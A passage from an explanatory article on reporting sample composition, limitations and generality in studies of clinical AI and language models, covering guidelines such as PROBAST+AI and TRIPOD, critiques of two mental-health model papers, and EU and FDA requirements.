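Many teams reuse the same datasets, so it also helps if the people who release a dataset describe it properly. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the STANDING Together recommendations, which have this as one aim. *Data Fit for Health Equity* reports that more than 350 people from 58 countries took part in four rounds of voting on them. According to HTN's *Research study involving 350 experts from 58 countries offers recommendations* (2025), the documentation should include a plain-language summary and list the groups in the data, any groups known to be missing and why they are missing. Researchers who use the data should identify in advance the groups for whom a model might work badly or cause harm.

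Two further guidelines cover chatbots. CONSORT-AI is for randomised trials of treatments that involve AI. It extends CONSORT, the general trial checklist, which already asks for a table of participants' baseline characteristics. CHART is for studies of chatbots that give health advice, where the sample is often a set of questions rather than a group of people. Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and Kocak (2026) added REFINE, a checklist for medical research on LLMs and similar models.

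### From reporting to judging

A complete report can describe a bad study, and *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) helps readers judge the study itself. It provides 18 questions for assessing a test of a model. One is whether the way researchers included and excluded people produced a representative dataset, and another is whether there was evidence that the sample size was reasonable. Readers can answer "no information", so a paper that doesn't describe its participants may be rated as having an "unclear" risk of bias, even if the study was good.

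The tool treats small and narrow samples differently. Moons and colleagues warn against confusing bias with the imprecision that comes from a small test sample. They also separate bias from applicability, which depends on how the assessor intends to use the model. The invented study might have a low risk of bias for students at that university but still raise serious concerns about applicability to a general practice.

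### Constraints on generality

Papers often end with a cursory list of limitations. In *Constraints on Generality* (2017), the psychologists Simons, Shoda and Lindsay proposed that every empirical paper also state which populations the authors expect the findings to apply to, and why. The statement would cover materials and procedures as well as people. For a clinical language model, the materials include the questions people answered, which made a large difference in the "Mirror" study.

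The authors of the invented study might write:

> We expect similar results in other volunteers aged 18 to 24 at this university who respond to the same writing prompt. Sensitivity probably depends on depression severity and the prompt. We don't know whether it depends on gender. We have no evidence about older adults, psychiatric patients or people writing in a second language.

A claim is easier to test when the authors state where they expect it to hold. If another team uses the same prompt at the same university and gets much worse results, the authors' expectation was wrong. If the model fails in a psychiatric clinic, the second team has learned something about a population the authors never claimed to cover.

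Authors could protect themselves by claiming almost nothing, for example that the result holds only for those 100 students in that month, but that would be useless to anyone deciding whether to adopt the model. Asking authors to explain why they drew the boundary where they did helps prevent this.

### Rewriting the invented study

Suppose the questionnaire was the PHQ-9, and the researchers built the model on texts by other students at the same university and fixed its threshold before the test. They could then revise the paper as follows.

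| | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Detecting Depression in Adults with Artificial Intelligence | Identifying Students with High PHQ-9 Scores from Their Writing: Internal Validation of a Language Model in 100 Volunteers at One University |
| Claim in the abstract | The model detects depression in adults with 80% sensitivity and works equally well for men and women. | Of 100 volunteers aged 18 to 24 (78 women), 20 scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9. The model flagged 16 of the 20 (sensitivity 80%, 95% CI 58% to 92%) and eight of the other 80 (specificity 90%, 81% to 95%). |
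| Limitations | Future research should use larger and more diverse samples. | Only four men scored above the cut-off, so we can't tell whether sensitivity differs between men and women. Nobody was over 24 or from outside the university where we built the model. We compared the model with a questionnaire, not a clinical interview. Two thirds of its flags were correct, but this share would be lower where fewer people are depressed. |

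The original limitation would fit almost any paper and doesn't affect the claim. In the new version, each limitation changes the wording of the title or abstract. Four depressed men are too few to support "works equally well", the age range rules out "adults", and without an interview, "depression" has to become "high PHQ-9 scores". The new claim is only 25 words longer, so word limits hardly justify leaving these changes out.

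### Two recent papers

*Multimodal Fusion with Pre-trained Models for Psychotherapy Outcome Prediction from Emotional Dynamics* (Hallmen, Funk and colleagues, 2026) describes its small sample well. The study used patients' faces, voices and words in recorded therapy sessions to estimate scores on nine scales that patients or therapists had filled in before or after the same session. The abstract gives the sample size, 106 sessions from 88 patients. The paper also reports that 62.5% of the patients were female, that their average age was 35, and that they saw 53 therapists, and it breaks down their primary diagnoses. It doesn't give the patients' ethnicity or education.

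The researchers report specific limitations. All the sessions took place in German at one university clinic that offered one style of cognitive behavioural therapy, and most patients contributed a single session. The researchers also say their models are not calibrated to assess individual patients and should not replace established questionnaires.

They also report that they trained about 380,000 configurations in the main part of their search. The average correlation with the real scores was 0.406 when they chose the best configuration for each scale and 0.281 when they used one configuration for all nine. They give both figures in the abstract and warn that the higher one may be too optimistic. The lower figure corresponds to about 8% of the variation in scores and the higher one to about 16%.

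The paper's wording is still sometimes stronger than its evidence. The "outcomes" are scores from the same session, but the introduction describes the results as "clinically meaningful outcome prediction", and a reader of the title might expect a model that predicts whether therapy will work.

In *K-SENSE*, Yadav (2026) tested a model for detecting stress and depression in social media posts. The test sets contained about 355 and 320 posts, and Yadav calls their size "the primary constraint on the strength of our claims". Yadav also warns that the results can't be assumed to hold for other languages, cultures or platforms, and does not claim that the model is ready for real-world use.

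The abstract is less clear about uncertainty. It reports F1 scores of 86.1 ± 0.6% for stress and 94.3 ± 0.8% for depression. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. The "± 0.6" is the standard deviation over five training runs, but a reader might take it for the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of posts. If 86.1% were a plain accuracy on 355 posts, its 95% interval would be about ±3.6 points.

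The abstract also reports an improvement of about 2.6 points in detecting stress over the strongest earlier model. In the paper's results, this is the gain over KC-Net, which scored 83.5%. Another model, SA-CL, scored 84.5%, so the gain over the strongest competitor was 1.6 points. Yadav reports a significance test for the larger gain but not the smaller one.

### Do authors follow the guidelines?

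Medical researchers have had the TRIPOD checklist since 2015, but many have not followed it closely. Collins and colleagues cite many reviews that found prediction studies leaving out key details. One of the later reviews, *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods*, looked at cancer research and concluded that reporting needed to improve.

Bleuze and colleagues found low rates of demographic reporting in articles on language models in mental health. These rates are discouraging, but they don't show that authors ignored the newest guidelines, because all the articles came out before TRIPOD-LLM and most were probably finished before TRIPOD+AI. Many of the authors published in engineering outlets and may never have had to fill in a medical checklist.

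McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022), in *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts*, say the evidence suggests that guidelines can make reports more complete, especially where the guidelines are well known. Collins and colleagues recommend that authors submit a completed checklist showing where each item appears in the paper, which would at least make omissions easier for an editor to spot.

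It is harder to establish whether guidelines change what authors conclude. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a scoring system for comparing the completeness of reporting across fields and checking whether it improves. But authors can report a study completely and still draw the wrong conclusion. The invented paper, for example, could list every volunteer's age and sex in a table yet claim in its abstract to detect depression in adults.

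### Objections

Detailed tables can identify people. The table in the "Mirror" study has three gender groups with one student each, and other students might guess who they are. If the paper also gave results by gender identity, it could reveal how depressed each of those three students was.

Authors can reduce the risk of identifying participants by merging small groups or reporting "fewer than five", as long as readers can't recover the hidden number by subtracting the other groups from the total. Merging hides differences within the merged group. The most useful facts about a narrow sample, such as that nobody was over 24, often identify no one. Privacy is a much stronger reason to withhold recordings than summaries. Hallmen and colleagues can't share their recordings because the patients didn't consent, but they could still publish the patients' average age, sex breakdown and diagnoses.

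Another objection is that ethnic categories don't carry over from one country to another. "Hispanic" is standard in American surveys but would make little sense in a German clinic, and French law restricts the collection of ethnic data. Requiring everyone to use the American list would make tables from other countries hard to interpret. The STANDING Together approach of choosing groups to suit the context is more practical, because authors can use their own country's categories and explain them. For a language model, they should also consider first language, dialect and years of schooling, which may affect people's writing more directly than ethnicity does.

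Researchers who use social media posts may have no demographic information to report. Collins and colleagues say that authors should state when something is unknown. Authors can usually still report the platform, the forums, the language, the dates and the number of users. *K-SENSE* reports the number of posts but not the number of users. Some researchers might have a model guess each user's age and sex from their posts, but the guesses would probably be least reliable for people who write unlike others of their age or sex.

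Authors can't claim that a result holds for a population if they don't know who was in the sample. If they used posts from Reddit users whose ages are unknown, for example, they can claim that a model detects posts that annotators labelled as depressed in English-language Reddit forums, but not that it detects depression in young adults, even if most Reddit users are young.

The most serious objection is that limitations sections become a formality. Bleuze and colleagues found that 164 of their 201 articles (81.6%) mentioned something related to bias or clinical usefulness. But the reviewers also divided model development into five steps, from choosing the problem to using the finished system, and found that 77 articles discussed only one step. Another 41 discussed three or more, including five that discussed every step. Data collection came up most often, in 107 articles, while 31 considered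 what happens after a model goes into use.

Moons and colleagues describe overinterpretation, or "spin", as a systematic problem in prediction research, and a limitations section doesn't prevent it. The *K-SENSE* abstract shows that it can occur even in a paper with an unusually frank limitations section. Editors could do more by checking the title and abstract against the participant table than by asking for another paragraph of limitations.

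### What regulators require

Reporting guidelines bind authors only if a journal or funder enforces them. Companies that sell medical AI also have to satisfy regulators.

The EU's AI Act requires the data used to train, tune and test a high-risk system to be relevant and sufficiently representative for its intended purpose, and to suit the people and setting it is intended for. High-risk systems include AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body, which would cover many depression screeners but not necessarily a wellbeing chatbot that makes no medical claims. The Act sets no minimum sample size, and it exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, so it doesn't govern what most of the papers described here must report. These rules were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025.

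A company that needs clearance or approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a device must provide evidence that suits the device's intended use. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that companies test AI devices on data representative of the intended patients and report performance for subgroups. FDA guidance is not legally binding, and some low-risk wellness products fall outside device regulation.

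Both approaches start from the model's intended use, so a company that sold the invented model only to universities would need less evidence than one that sold it to general practices.
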